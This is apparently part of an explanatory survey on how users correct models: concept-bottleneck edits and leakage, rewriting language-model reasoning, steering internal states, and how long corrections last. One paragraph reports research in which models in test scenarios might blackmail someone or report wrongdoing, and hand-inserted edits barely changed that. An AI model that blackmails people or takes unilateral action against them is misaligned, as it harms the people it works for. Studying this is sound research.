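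### Editing concepts

A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, lets a user correct its reasons without retraining it. One part of the network predicts concepts that people understand, such as "has a hooked beak", from a picture. A second part predicts the answer from those concepts. When a user overwrites a wrong concept, the second part recalculates the answer.

For example, suppose the second part identifies one species of bird with this score:

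score = 3 × hooked beak + 2 × red wing − 3

The first part gives "red wing" a value of 1 but "hooked beak" only 0.2, because a branch hides the beak. The score is −0.4, which a standard formula converts to a probability of 40%. A birdwatcher who can see the beak changes the 0.2 to 1, which raises the score to 2 and the probability to 88%. She has edited the number the model uses, so nobody has to transfer her correction from a surrogate to the model.

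This works as intended only if the concept values represent what they are named for. They can carry other information that helps the second part, a fault known as leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classifies people as male or female and stores the name of a basketball team in the value for "young". Values of 0.81 and 0.83 look the same to a reader, but the second part could treat them differently. Leakage doesn't lower accuracy, so it is hard to notice. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it as accuracy beyond what the true concepts could support. If the best possible predictor using the true concepts scores 80% and the model scores 85%, the extra five points must come from other information.

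Leakage also makes corrections unpredictable. A user who changes "young" from 0.83 to 1 erases whatever else the value contained, and the model's answer may get worse even though the concept is now right. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), replacing all the predicted concepts with the true ones raised accuracy in three models but sharply lowered it in a fourth. Restricting concepts to yes or no limits how much can leak, but *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that such models start from lower accuracy and improve much more slowly when users correct only a few concepts.

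Users will usually correct only a few concepts, since a model may have hundreds. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of correcting only some of them. They used photographs of 200 bird species and models with 50 concepts each, plus an extra channel for information the concepts don't cover. They corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. Some of the models had been trained specifically to perform well once every concept was correct, and on average they did. Yet in 91.2% of the orders, the model's average error was at some point higher than before any correction.

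Verghese and colleagues suggest that the second part learns to work with the first part's usual mistakes and with the extra channel. Correcting one concept alone can then produce a combination that did not occur in training. They added a training penalty for any correction that increases the error, which lowered the share of orders with a harmful stage to 51.4% and cut the average size of the worst harm by 92.6%. Accuracy without corrections stayed at about 78%. The harm was small on average even before this change, but every correction in the experiment was true. A user who makes a true correction and sees a worse answer may reasonably stop correcting the model.

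### Editing what a language model writes

Anyone can replace a bad step in a language model's written reasoning with a better one, but a model that continues from the edited text may not follow the new step. *Thought Branches* (2025) examined reasoning in scenarios where a model might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Handwritten edits, and sentences taken from other models or contexts, had almost no effect on how often models did either. The models often ignored the inserted sentence or quickly wrote something that overrode it. Alternative sentences that the model itself had produced at the same point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the behaviour.

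Replacing more of the reasoning also has more effect. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combined the prompt from one decision with the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning from another that had led to a different action. The borrowed reasoning substantially influenced what the model was about to do. In a separate test, the influence of smaller edits weakened as the model came to prefer one action strongly. A user's correction is therefore least likely to matter when it changes a single sentence after the model has nearly settled on an action.

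Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, edited a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of a model's internal states instead of the model's reasoning. Small reasoning models often stop to write "Wait" and check their work. At points just before a "Wait", Vitenko replaced the description's prediction of doubt with a prediction that the solution would continue, then applied the change to the state as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had with "rabbit" and "mouse". The edit reduced how often the model began its next paragraph with doubt from 96.5% to 74.2%, while a random change of the same size reduced it to 94.1%.

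The descriptions did not have to be accurate for this to work. One quoted a sentence that was not in the reasoning, and the autoencoder recovered only about 30% of the variation in the model's states during reasoning. An unfaithful explanation may therefore still support a correction, but Vitenko did not test whether generic text, written without looking at the model's state, would have worked as well. If it would, the description added nothing, and the edit was just an unusual way of giving the model an instruction.

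### How far an edit spreads

To get a stronger effect, Vitenko averaged the edits from 35 points in one solution and added the result at almost every paragraph break in new solutions. The table compares this with an ordinary instruction to solve the problem concisely. Accuracy changes are in percentage points.

| Mathematics questions | Text saved by added edit | Change in accuracy | Text saved by instruction | Change in accuracy |
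|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,319 school-level questions | 45.8% | −0.82 | 34.9% | −0.09 |
| The 322 harder ones among them | 51.0% | −0.16 | 32.1% | +2.64 |
| 500 more advanced questions | 31.3% | −3.05 | 23.9% | −1.75 |

An edit that is right for one solution can do harm when a system applies it to all of them. The added edit saved more text than the instruction but did more damage. On the advanced questions, it did not reduce accuracy at the easiest level but reduced it by 8.2 points at the hardest, probably because it suppressed useful checks along with needless ones. On competition problems, it had two unintended effects on the small model, which lost 7 points and switched into Chinese in 37% of its answers.

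Further training would change the model's weights, which neither the added edit nor the instruction did. The correction would then apply in every conversation without anyone repeating it. But the model uses the same weights for other tasks, so a developer who changes them has to check for side effects well beyond the answer that prompted the correction.

Researchers have explored the same choice in simpler systems. Teso and colleagues describe a system by Daly and colleagues that displays its logic as rules and stores users' edits in a layer on top of the unchanged model. The edits take effect without retraining, but results get worse when the edited rules differ too much from what the model learned. Another system, FROTE, can handle larger differences because it generates training examples that follow the edited rules and retrains the model on them. For language models, a saved instruction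 resembles the layer and further training resembles FROTE. If the comparison holds, an instruction should be enough for a small adjustment, but a model instructed to do something very different from its usual behavior may keep reverting to that behavior.

### Lasting and reversible corrections

The methods differ in how long a correction lasts and in what a user has to do to take it back:

| Correction | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
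|---|---|---|
| Change a weight or graph in a readable model | Until someone changes it again or retrains the model | Restore the old value |
| Penalize a marked feature | As long as the trained weights stay in use | Remove the mark and retrain, or return to a saved copy |
| Add counterexamples | As long as they stay in the training data | Delete them and retrain |
| Overwrite a concept | For that one input | Restore the old value |
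| Rewrite a step of written reasoning | For that one answer | Generate the answer again |
| Store an instruction or a layer of rules | As long as the system applies it | Delete it |
| Add an edit to the model's internal states | As long as the system adds it | Stop adding it |

Only a readable model makes a correction lasting, easy to undo and certain to reach the part of the model that makes decisions. A stored instruction is nearly as convenient, but a language model may not follow it. With a neural network, a developer can make corrections lasting and reversible by keeping every mark or counterexample in a separate list and retraining from the original data whenever the list changes. This is practical for a small classifier like Alice's, but far too expensive for a large model with millions of users, who would each want a different list.
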